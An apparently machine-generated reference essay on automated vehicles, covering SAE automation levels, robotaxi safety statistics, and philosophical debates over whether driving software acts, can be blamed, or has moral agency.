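# Automated Vehicles, Agency and Responsibility: Meaningful Human Control and Human Values in Driving Automation

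## How driving is divided between people and software

An automated vehicle is a car, van, bus or truck whose software does some or all of the driving. Most private buyers know automation as features that steer and hold speed on the motorway while a person watches the road. Robotaxi firms run taxis with nobody in the driving seat. In both cases, software does work that one person used to do alone, and other people, many of them far from the road, now also influence how the vehicle behaves.

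When a human driver hits a pedestrian, nobody doubts whose act it was, even if they disagree about blame. But philosophers disagree about whether a vehicle steered by software acts at all, who should answer for the injuries it causes, and how to make it drive by human values. Much of the recent work uses the term "meaningful human control", the idea from the debate over autonomous weapons that people should stay responsible for an automated system even when none of them is operating it.

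### The levels of automation

Engineers describe the split between person and software on a scale from 0 to 5. The scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a standard that the engineering society SAE International first issued in 2014 and revised again in September 2026. SAE calls the work of driving the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, braking and accelerating from moment to moment, watching the road, and reacting to what happens on it. The task does not include choosing where to go, so even when a robotaxi performs all of it, a person still enters the destination.

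| Level | What the software does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, and supervises throughout | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives, and supervises throughout | General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise |
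| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Takes over after an alert or an evident malfunction | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot (on sale in Germany from 2022) |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions and deals with its own failures | Need not take over to keep the trip safe | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Need not drive at all | None exists |

Older writing often uses the names in the 2021 edition: partial automation for Level 2, conditional for Level 3, high for Level 4 and full for Level 5. The level applies to the feature engaged at the time, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town.

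For questions of responsibility, the important division is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 and below, the human is driving, even when their hands and feet are doing little. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, offers a simple test: a person who is supposed to be paying attention is still driving. Level 2 and Level 4 cars differ in the job their designers have left to the human, though a passenger may find them hard to tell apart when the Level 2 car is performing well. A person who neglects that job still has it. In SAE International's example, a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control and stops monitoring the road still has the role of driver.

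A level of automation defines who should do what, but doesn't guarantee that people can do their part. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of the American car insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising a Level 2 system wears down attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

Every feature below Level 5 also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its engineers designed it. One feature might cover traffic jams on a freeway, another a single neighbourhood in good weather. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a developer that announces a level and a domain makes a promise to the public about what the feature can do. The promise does not apply outside the domain, which is one reason a crash investigator will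 want to know exactly where the car was and what the weather was like.

Level 3 is awkward because the driver may stop watching but must take back the wheel when the system issues a request to intervene. An early summary by SAE International defines this request as a notice that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. Under the 2026 wording, the driver must also respond to evident malfunctions, so someone reading a newspaper must notice, without any alert, that a piece of the suspension has broken. If the alert comes too late or the driver is slow to respond, both driver and manufacturer may face a claim, and the National Law Review reports that some carmakers have given up on Level 3 for this reason. IIHS says cars with Level 3 systems are very rare.

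At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over the driving. If the software cannot handle a situation, it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself.

### How many there are, and how safely they drive

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that at the start of September 2026 it was opening to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities. Later that month, Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reported a fleet of more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities. The service sells over 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). In California alone, it completed a record 1,528,823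 driverless rides in September, but Hubbard (2026) found from the state regulator's data that nearly half its miles carry no passenger (*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That total is still tiny compared with ordinary traffic. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so they drive more than Waymo's total in an average hour.

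Supervised systems are far more common. In China, 70.5% of passenger vehicles (presumably new ones) had Level 2 systems, according to government data from July cited in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Many carmakers also offer them in the United States. Most people who share the driving with software are therefore drivers with a duty to supervise it.

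The best independent comparison with human drivers is the one IIHS published in July 2026. Robotaxi companies must report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They took the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and non-events, and read the accounts of the remaining 736 crashes. They judged that only 22% met this standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driverless, over about 50 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Per mile, that was 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had in the same places and years, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

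Waymo's results varied by city. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo did not use freeways during the study period, so the result does not extend to them. It also notes that a car that often runs empty has fewer people in it to hurt, which lowers the injury rate but cannot explain the overall drop in crashes. The researchers had mileage only for Waymo because other companies do not disclose theirs, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate for those companies.

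Waymo's own figures cover five times the distance and look even better, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of street and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. The company chose the method, which raises the human injury figures to account for unreported crashes. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to measure deaths separately. Some critics cited by Infobae object that the comparison sets new cars with expensive sensors against the average American car, including old models and distracted drivers, and so mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car, but it matters less to pedestrians, who share the street with old cars and distracted drivers too.

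On this evidence, Waymo's cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where they run. At the company's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its driverless cars had been in about 180 such crashes by the end of June. Other drivers probably caused many of them. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, reports that Level 4 vehicles were unlikely to be the main contributor to a crash, and that Waymo's rate of running into the back of another vehicle was 91% lower than the human rate. But the software's driving contributed to some of the crashes, and those cars had no driver who could be asked what happened.

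### The people in the chain

Even a car with an empty driving seat has a good many people behind it. Those who come up in arguments about responsibility are:

- The designers, who write and train the software, and who settle what it will do when it is unsure.
- The manufacturer, which builds and sells the vehicle. It may be a different company from the one that supplies the software.
- The fleet company, which decides where and when the vehicles run, and maintains them.
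- The remote assistant, an employee at a screen who advises a vehicle when its software is stuck.
- The safety driver, who sits at the wheel of a test vehicle, watches, and takes over if something goes wrong.
- The driver, a private person in the driving seat of their own car.
- The passenger, who in a robotaxi picks the destination and does little else.
- The regulator, who sets conditions for putting vehicles on the road and can demand reports or recalls.

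The remote assistant is a new role. When SAE International (2021) revised its standard, it added terms that distinguish remote assistance, in which a human advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself, from remote driving, in which a distant person performs the driving task. Remote assistance is becoming a recognised occupation, and in August 2026 an industry consortium, AVSC (2026), published voluntary guidance on how to train, qualify and assess the people who do it, including the design of their screens and their well-being at work.

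A vehicle need not involve everyone on the list. A private Level 2 car has a driver but no fleet company, whereas a fleet company operates a robotaxi without a driver. In both cases, several people shaped what the vehicle did, mostly through choices they made long beforehand.

### Two crashes in 2016

The philosopher Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), begins with two events that the literature has returned to ever since.

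On 14 February 2016, one of Google's test cars, with a test driver aboard, ran into a bus in Mountain View, California. Nobody was hurt, but the car had some damage. Google's cars had been in collisions before, but each time a human driver had been blamed. This time the company wrote in its accident report, "We clearly bear some responsibility". It promised to update the software to better predict what buses and other large vehicles will do.

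In May of the same year, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot feature engaged collided with a truck that its sensors had not detected. The man in the Tesla died instantly, in what Nyholm describes as the first fatal crash of this kind. Tesla expressed sympathy for the family and stated that the customer is "always in control and responsible". It too promised an improvement, with sensors better at detecting moving objects in strong sunlight.

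Autopilot was a Level 2 feature, so under SAE's definitions the man who died was the driver, whether or not he was watching the road. Those definitions do not establish whether he had the kind of control that would make the crash his fault.

### Kinds of responsibility

Part of the trouble with the two companies' statements is that "responsible" has several meanings. Anything that helped bring about a crash is causally responsible for it, even a patch of ice. Someone is morally responsible if they can fittingly be praised or blamed, and legally responsible if the law will punish them or make them pay. Each kind of responsibility can exist without the others. An employer may owe damages for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong, and someone who drives home drunk deserves blame for doing so even if no crash happens. Nyholm thinks that by promising better sensors, Tesla in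 effect conceded that its product may have helped cause the death, while denying legal and perhaps moral responsibility.

Besides blame and liability for what has already happened, people and organizations have duties about what happens next, such as a fleet company's duty to maintain its brakes or a regulator's duty to act on a pattern of crashes. These duties can fall on someone who is not to blame for the past. For example, an engineer who could not have foreseen a fault still has to fix it once it is discovered. Both companies took on such a duty in 2016 when they promised changes to their cars, although only one accepted any responsibility for the crash.

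Blame causes most of the philosophical difficulty because it is the kind of responsibility with the strictest conditions. On the usual account, a candidate for blame must meet three conditions. They must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They must have had causal control over what happened, so that it depended on what they did. And they must have known, or been in a position where they should have known, what they were doing and what might come of it. The "should have known" standard matters particularly for companies, since a firm that skips a test cannot plead ignorance of what the test would have shown.

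The first condition leans on the idea of responding to reasons. To respond to reasons is to notice what counts for or against an act, and to act differently when those considerations are different. (A theory of responsibility built on this idea, under the name of guidance control, lies behind the main account of meaningful human control.)

Someone accused of causing harm can escape blame in three ways. A justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was wrong, as when a driver crosses a solid line to avoid a child. An excuse admits that something bad happened but denies that the driver had the control or knowledge that blame requires, as when well-maintained brakes fail without warning. An exemption means that the accused cannot be blamed for anything. A toddler who releases the handbrake and sends the family car into a neighbour's wall has caused the damage, but needs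 neither a justification nor an excuse. Nobody blames the handbrake either, but that is because it did not act, whereas the toddler did. Whether driving software is like the toddler, the handbrake or neither depends on what counts as acting.

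## Does an automated vehicle act?

Philosophers call anything that acts an agent. There is a short argument that an automated vehicle is one:

1. Anything that pursues goals on the basis of representations of its surroundings is an agent.
2. An automated vehicle pursues goals on the basis of representations of its surroundings.
3. So an automated vehicle is an agent.

A representation here is an internal state that stands for something outside the system and can be wrong about it. The Tesla in the 2016 crash drove on as if the road ahead were clear. A handbrake cannot be wrong about the road, because it has no internal state that stands for the road.

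Nyholm bases the argument on an imaginary robot from the philosopher Philip Pettit. The robot moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape. When it finds one, it moves it, for example into a bucket; otherwise it keeps looking. Pettit counts this as a simple kind of agency because the robot pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings, even though it may be unable to do anything else and doesn't understand why anyone would want the objects moved. Anything that meets this standard is a minimal agent, whether or not it can grasp moral reasons.

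### A ladder of agency

Nyholm ranks four kinds of agency, each within a limited domain such as traffic. Pettit's robot has the most basic kind.

| Kind of agency | What the agent does | Automated car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursues goals on the basis of representations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Does this within rules or principles that constrain how it may pursue them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
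| Supervised and deferential | Does this while some authority watches, and can stop it or take over | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also act without supervision |
| Responsible | Pursues goals within rules, understands criticism of its conduct, and can defend or change that conduct on principle | No | No | Yes |

An automated vehicle shows basic agency because it uses its sensors and an internal model of the street to head for a destination, just as a footballer shows basic agency by trying to score. Its agency is also principled, because its makers programmed it to obey traffic law, much as a footballer keeps to the rules of the game. It is supervised, as a footballer is by a referee, because either the person inside or the engineers who monitor and update it can step in. But it is not a responsible agent, because it cannot discuss the reasons for and against what it did.

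A small child has the same pattern of answers. It can cross a room to get its toys and follow its parents' rules while they watch, but it cannot yet argue about whether the rules are any good. The match isn't perfect. The child can do far more than drive, and will soon learn to argue. It can also play with its toys simply because it wants to, whereas the car goes to the grocery store because somebody needs groceries. (Nyholm concludes from this last difference that the car acts together with people and not on its own.)

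Two of the answers about the car fit less well now than they did in 2017. A driving model that has learned from examples may stop at red lights without containing an explicit rule about them, much as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. It is hard to tell from outside whether such a car follows a principle or just has a good habit. Supervision has also become looser. Nobody in a driverless robotaxi is ready to take the wheel, and engineers who later improve the software cannot prevent a crash that has already happened. The company can still pull its cars off the road, so the robotaxi has a supervisor, though a more distant one than a parent or a referee.

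### From a thermostat to a car that gives reasons

If the definition of a minimal agent includes too much, it tells us little about cars. A thermostat has a goal of sorts, keeping a room at 20 degrees, and a sensor whose state represents the temperature. The sensor can be wrong if the sun is shining on it. In lecture slides on artificial intelligence, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) count the thermostat as an agent with a goal that people have delegated to it, but a trivial agent because its decisions are trivial. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, take a similar view of a motion-sensitive light switch. They are more willing to attribute agency to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty. Its task explains its path across the floor, which would not be true of a speck of dust that drifted along the same path.

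In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung calls a system goal-directed if it aims for some state in many kinds of situation and maintains that state when something disturbs it. A pocket calculator is not goal-directed, since it gives correct answers without seeking out or maintaining anything. A thermostat restores the temperature after someone opens a window, but it copes with only one kind of situation, so it is probably a borderline case.

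Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down to keep its distance from a slower car. It represents something more specific than the thermostat does, a vehicle at a certain distance, and its two aims can conflict. Otherwise it works in much the same way, by measuring a quantity and correcting it, so anyone who accepts that the thermostat acts should accept that cruise control does too.

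A robotaxi also chooses means to an end. The passenger gives it a destination, and the software works out the lanes, gaps and turns. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be of little use if the rider had to specify every action, and it must also react in a split second without consulting anyone. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls the destination a transient goal, which is complete on arrival, and safety an invariant goal, which has to hold for the whole trip. Since the car cannot control pedestrians or other traffic, it has to anticipate how they will respond to its possible actions and plan accordingly.

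There is a strong case that a robotaxi has minimal agency. Someone who knows its destination but nothing about its software can predict that it will look for another route if roadworks close a street. Knowing a thermostat's goal, by contrast, makes its behaviour hardly any easier to predict, because its mechanism is about as simple as the goal.

Some recent driving models also generate written reasons. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model small enough to run on a vehicle's own computer. It takes under a fifth of a second to produce a driving path from camera video, the car's recent motion and navigation instructions. When the situation calls for it, the model also writes a short causal account, such as "nudge left due to the stopped truck". Responsible agency requires the ability to defend one's reasons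 for acting. A reason the model writes is the car's reason for acting only if it affects what the car does, so writing reasons may not bring the car any closer to defending them.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models by rewriting the models' own sentences. They kept the camera images the same, changed the text to call for a different manoeuvre, and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning, to allow for sensitivity to wording, and compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, an earlier model in NVIDIA's series, changing the meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more when the researchers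 deleted the text or replaced it with dots than when they changed its meaning.

The researchers also checked whether the cars went in the direction described in their unedited text. When Alpamayo-1.5's text described going left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. The measure is crude, since a car that nudges left around a truck and then returns to its lane does not end up on the left. But AutoVLA's path matched its text in 66 of 74 scenes from the same set of recordings and 187 of 202 from another. So AutoVLA's text usually describes what the car is about to do, even though changing the text has little effect on the driving, and it may be more like a commentary than a decision. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, reports that some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual information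 without making the path depend on the text.

A second experiment is more worrying for the argument that vehicles are agents, because it concerns what the car sees and not only what it writes. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, put stationary obstacles in front of Alpamayo-1.5 in simulation. Its planned paths ran into the obstacle 58.1% of the time. Yet the obstacle was not missing from the model's internal representation of the scene, where a simple decoder could detect it almost perfectly. The planned speed mostly followed how fast the car had been going. In another test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead so that it stood across the lane. The share of written accounts demanding a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, and the distance the car planned to travel changed by 0.41 metres. (Turning the vehicle also changed the camera image,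 so they treat this test as supporting evidence only.)

So a system can represent a hazard, and even write a sentence about it, without acting on either. The failure is partial. In 24 simulated scenes where the car had to brake for a vehicle stopped ahead, it slowed by about two metres per second but still hit the vehicle in 13. The images influenced its steering much more than its speed. Alpamayo-1.5 therefore still looks like a minimal agent, but one that responds to its surroundings unevenly. Both studies used recorded or simulated scenes, and neither tested Alpamayo 2 Edge or a commercial robotaxi.

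### Objections

One reason to deny that even a robotaxi acts is that other people set its goals. The passenger picks the destination, while designers and lawmakers decide how it should treat safety and traffic rules. Nyholm accepts this but still calls the car an agent, since a child who rakes leaves on a parent's instructions is also acting. A human taxi driver doesn't choose the destination either. *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (2025) defines agency so that the goals may come from outside, and treats autonomy as a separate property. On that definition, a machine that runs fixed routines without help has a lot of autonomy but very little agency.

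The taxi driver could refuse the fare, though, or find another job. Chai and Railton similarly observe that people and other animals form and revise their ultimate goals, while today's AI systems can mostly choose only sub-goals and plans. This difference matters for who should answer for the trip. But it seems that someone can act without having any say over their goals, as a conscript does when digging a trench under orders.

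Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They define agency as the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and they think the direction has to come from the system itself. Their example is a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings to stay alive. They argue that current AI systems only appear to have goals, because these systems optimise objectives that their designers fixed in advance, do not learn from experience as it happens, and cannot shape their own engagement with the world. They allow an automated vehicle only "basic machine autonomy", meaning it can follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without a human guiding it in real time. This distinguishes it from a remote-controlled car but does not make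 it an agent.

Part of this argument fits chatbots better than vehicles. The system that Formosa and colleagues discuss most is ChatGPT, which waits for a prompt and answers in text, whereas a robotaxi continually senses and moves through a street. And if a goal that came from elsewhere cannot be genuine, then the bacterium's goal is not genuine either, since evolution fixed it. Dung argues for a different reason that a definition of agency should be neutral about where an agent came from, since otherwise it could not cover machines or groups, which did not evolve by natural selection. It is also unclear why an agent must keep learning. A robotaxi may well learn nothing from one trip to the next until its engineers update it, but a person with severe amnesia, who cannot form new memories, can still act, for example by making a cup of tea.

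The replies do not address the fact that the bacterium has something at stake. It dies if it fails, whereas a robotaxi loses nothing if it never reaches the airport. Those who think that only a system that maintains itself can have goals of its own will deny that any car is an agent, however well it drives. Self-maintenance seems too strict a condition on acting, since people act for many ends unrelated to staying alive. It is more plausible as a condition on having interests that matter.

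Another objection comes from the classical philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that what someone does is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Suppose a driver turns the wheel, changes lane and cuts off a cyclist in one movement. The driver meant to change lane but not to cut off the cyclist. Because the movement was intentional under one description, cutting off the cyclist was also the driver's action. A sneeze is not an action, because it is not intentional under any description. On this view, the robotaxi acts only if it means to do something.

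Nyholm does not object to this approach in general, but thinks that with machines it is better to ask first what functions they can perform. That postpones the question of intention, which depends on what acting for a reason involves. Patrick Butlin argues that some learning systems already act for reasons, because they represent the results of their actions and how valuable those results are, and choose on that basis. Dung thinks this standard is too weak. On his the system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine with different goals and revise in the light of evidence, and if it can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. No current vehicle has been shown to do that. Some driving models write out reasons, but the text is only loosely connected to the driving, which counts against the claim that they meet Dung's standard. But Dung leaves open whether there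 are less sophisticated ways to act for a reason. If there were none, toddlers and most animals would not act intentionally either. It seems better to say that intentional action in this full sense is one kind of action, and that the robotaxi hasn't been shown to be capable of it.

A last objection is that goals are only a convenient way of talking about machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as wanting to capture the queen, whatever is going on in its circuits. Dung uses this idea to define minimal goal-directedness. In this sense, a system has a goal when attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. A sceptic will answer that the usefulness of a description to an observer is not a fact about the car.

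But whether the attribution is useful depends on how the car behaves, and Dung follows Dennett in treating the patterns in its behaviour as objective. Unlike a mere figure of speech, the attribution can also be false, because it leads to predictions that can fail. Someone who thought Alpamayo-1.5 was set on avoiding obstacles would have predicted that it would stop for a parked car, but Cercola and colleagues found that it often did not.

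The sceptic is right that prediction leaves out how the system produces its behaviour. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed control, in which an animal works out what each available action would lead to and how good that would be, from habit, in which it has learned what to do in which situation. Two cars could behave alike on ordinary streets while one used goal-directed control and the other habit. An engineer could tell them apart by looking at the software, or by changing what an action leads to and seeing whether the car adjusts.

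### Agency by degrees

These disputes are hard to settle partly because each side uses "agency" to mean a different feature. Dung proposes keeping several of these features and scoring them separately, on five dimensions. The robotaxi in the table is a Level 4 vehicle without a safety driver, and its scores are based on interpreting the definitions, not on measurements.

| Dimension | What raises the score | Robotaxi |
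|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Maintaining preferred states in many situations; at the high end, weighing the value of expected outcomes | Clearly above the minimum; high only if the software compares the outcomes of possible actions |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; at the high end, learning, and acquiring goals the designers did not intend | Moderate: it runs by itself once it has a trip, but does not take up new ends |
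| Efficacy | Changing the physical world without human help or monitoring | High on most of a trip, lower when it needs a remote assistant |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over a long period, with a learned sense of what is useful for later | Moderate: seconds ahead for its path, a whole trip for its route |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | None shown |

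On this account, one system has more agency than another if its profile is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A robotaxi has more agency than a thermostat, and more than the same car would have with a supervising driver, because a human who watches and corrects a system lowers its efficacy. Not every pair can be ranked. A cat scores higher than the robotaxi on autonomy because it picks up new preferences over its life, but it may not plan as far ahead as a robotaxi does when crossing a city. If so, there is no answer to which of them has more agency, and the account does not require one.

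Two robotaxis could drive the same route and still differ in their agency, because some of the scores depend on engineering details that a passenger cannot see. Dung counts planning towards agency only if the system has learned which steps are useful for later ones. A route-finder that follows a search procedure written by its programmers would score nothing for planning, even if it found the perfect route. A model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for how a whole episode turns out, would score something.

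Chai and Railton give a similar account, based on seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They put more weight on learning from mistakes, and a vehicle whose software stays fixed between updates would score poorly on this.

According to Dung, a system must be at least minimally goal-directed to be an agent, because without goals it has nothing to plan, pursue or have reasons about. By that test, a handbrake is not an agent, a thermostat is a borderline case and a robotaxi is an agent. Bacteria also pass, so being an agent in this sense implies little about a system. It does mean that the robotaxi's own driving can be part of the explanation of a crash, in a way that a handbrake's behaviour cannot. Whether anyone could fairly blame the robotaxi depends on capacities that a minimal agent may lack.

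## Can a vehicle be blamed or wronged?

Formosa and colleagues distinguish two kinds of moral standing. A moral agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them, so it can be fitting to blame it. A moral patient has interests that count morally in their own right, so it is possible to wrong it. Most adults are both. Their example of a patient that is not a moral agent is a bear that takes food from a campsite. The bear is an agent in the ordinary sense, because it wants the food, finds it and carries it off, but nobody thinks it has done anything morally wrong. It is still a moral patient, because anyone who tortured it for fun would be wronging it. A bacterium also pursues goals, but it is presumably neither a moral agent nor a moral patient.

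A robotaxi's minimal agency does not show that anyone can fairly blame it or that anyone owes it consideration. Fair blame and consideration both depend on further capacities, and philosophers disagree most about whether the capacity to feel is one of them.

### The case against blaming machines

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that it is. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
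2. Only a being that values something can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
4. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves just as a moral person does but feels nothing. Suppose a moral zombie is standing on a woman's foot and steps off when she says that it hurts. Véliz doubts that her pain was the zombie's reason for moving, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, because it has no experience of aching arms. Its "values" are at most a list of items with numerical weights.

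Véliz argues that the burden of proof falls on those who think algorithms feel. She admits that nobody can prove they feel nothing, but points out that nobody can prove it of rocks either. Few people would dispute that cars feel nothing. The third premise is the controversial one. Véliz thinks a moral agent must have felt some pain, because otherwise it couldn't imagine what others feel and would have no motive to act. It needn't have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

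The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a different argument. They argue that nobody can program a machine to make moral judgements, because nobody can write morality down as a complete set of instructions. Véliz agrees, and gives the example of a programmer who tries to stop a machine from causing suffering by programming it never to make people cry. A machine following that rule will not vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the next unforeseen case will need another one, because the rule is only a stand-in for morality.

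This is a good argument against writing every rule by hand. But Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that if rules are the problem, the fault lies in how people program machines, not in the machines' lack of consciousness. Many driving models learn from recorded driving rather than from hand-written rules. They may still learn what drivers usually do as a stand-in for what drivers should do, and the two are not always the same.

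The philosopher Deborah Johnson objects to machine moral agency because she thinks a moral agent must have intentions of its own that cause its actions. A computer system differs from a landslide because people made it for a purpose, but that purpose belongs to its designers and users. Johnson therefore treats computer systems as components of human moral action, and argues that anyone evaluating such an action should consider the designer, the artefact and the user together.

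A system can act on goals that come from someone else, like the child who rakes leaves for a parent, but the origin of those goals might keep it from deserving blame. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte discuss an argument by Hakli and Mäkelä that compares a robot to a person whose character was created by a manipulator. Many people would excuse such a person, and engineers likewise give every robot its character.

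### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid the dispute about feelings and intentions by leaving mental states out of the definition. An observer first chooses which features of a system to look at, which they call a level of abstraction. At that level, an agent must have three properties:

- Interactivity: it changes state in response to a stimulus.
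- Autonomy: it can also change state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Morality is then a threshold on the observed features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

Suppose the observer measures *d*, the distance between a car and the nearest pedestrian, and sets the threshold at one metre. The car is good as long as all its actions keep *d* at or above one metre, and evil once it lets *d* fall below that. A robotaxi is clearly interactive, and it is autonomous if it can set off without a prompt. Whether it is adaptable is less clear. If its rules change only when engineers update them, it is adaptable only if the observer counts the engineers as part of the system.

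The one-metre threshold treats a careless near miss and a swerve to save a child alike unless someone adds an exception, which brings back the problem of stand-ins. The account also has less bearing on blame than it may seem to. Véliz reports that Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable for an evil if it is the source of that evil, but responsible only if it also had the right mental states. Véliz replies that calling something a moral agent simply means that it can be responsible. In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) suggests that both sides may be partly right, because being an agent whose actions can be wrong is different from being one who can be responsible for those wrongs. On either view, finding that a car crossed the threshold would be a reason to take it off the road, but not yet a reason to blame it.

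### Four capacities, with or without feeling

Semler gives a more demanding defence of machine moral agency, keeping the usual standards but arguing that they do not require feeling. Semler defines a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for its actions. The four capacities such an agent most needs, Semler argues, do not depend on phenomenal consciousness, which a thing has if there is something it is like to be that thing. The agent does need access to its own information for reasoning and memory, but a computer can have that. The argument concerns what is possible in principle, but the four capacities are also a useful test for the driving systems now on the road.

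**Action.** The action must be intentional, which on the standard theory means that beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that these states need not feel like anything. Someone who packs a passport for a trip to Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but has no experience of believing it. A robotaxi has minimal agency, but nobody has shown that it acts intentionally. Semler concludes in a thesis that current language models and reinforcement-learning systems do not act intentionally, because they have no mental states.

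A moral agent must be able to use concepts such as wrongness and harm accurately and flexibly, and to tell moral rules from mere conventions. Semler's opponents say that nobody can have the concept of pain without having felt pain. Semler replies that we think about other people's pain in the third person all the time, and that a being could know that pain is bad, that people want to avoid it and how it affects them, without knowing how it feels. A driving system may penalize hitting a pedestrian more than crossing a lane marking, but it can do that without understanding why one rule is moral and the other a convention. There is no good evidence that any current car understands this difference.

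**Responsiveness to moral reasons.** Semler divides this into noticing morally relevant features, treating them as reasons, and changing one's decision when the reasons change. For example, a man choosing between two ways home has to notice that taking the shorter one would injure a bystander, count that against it, and take the longer one. Current cars do some of this, since they detect pedestrians and usually brake for them, and would have driven on if the road had been clear. But Cercola and colleagues found with Alpamayo-1.5 that detection does not guarantee braking. It is also doubtful that a car treats the pedestrian's safety as a moral reason. If it did, it would probably also respond to an injured man on the pavement who needs help but is not in the way, and a system designed only to avoid collisions is not built to do that.

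Moral understanding of why an act is wrong includes being able to follow an explanation of it, explain it in your own words, and draw a conclusion about a similar case. Semler takes this list from the philosopher Alison Hills and notes that it doesn't include feeling. No driving system has shown these abilities in a way that guides its driving. A model may output "nudge left due to the stopped truck", which gives a cause for the manoeuvre but doesn't explain why hitting the driver would be wrong.

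Current cars therefore fail even Semler's test, for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Véliz and Semler disagree only about what a much more capable machine could be. Semler's best example is the octopus. We have no idea what an octopus's suffering is like, yet we understand that it is wrong to cause it, so this understanding does not seem to come from our own experience. Véliz can answer that we do at least know what some suffering is like. Semler admits that no being has ever had moral understanding without any feeling, which makes the argument partly speculative. Semler also admits that the argument will not persuade people who put emotions at the centre of responsibility.

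It seems that a being without feelings could know what it ought to do, but it is harder to say whether it could care about doing it. Semler thinks it could simply want other people to be well off, which raises the question of whether a machine can want anything.

### Two taxi drivers

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, think that some machines can want things, and that this is enough for one kind of blame, the kind that is fitting when an action reveals something bad about the agent. If Babila steps on your foot to hurt you, you can fairly call her cruel. If someone pushes Abegail onto your foot, it hurts just as much, but this reveals nothing about her. An agent who can be blamed in this way is responsible in what philosophers call the attributability sense, which does not imply that the agent deserves punishment or even owes anyone an explanation.

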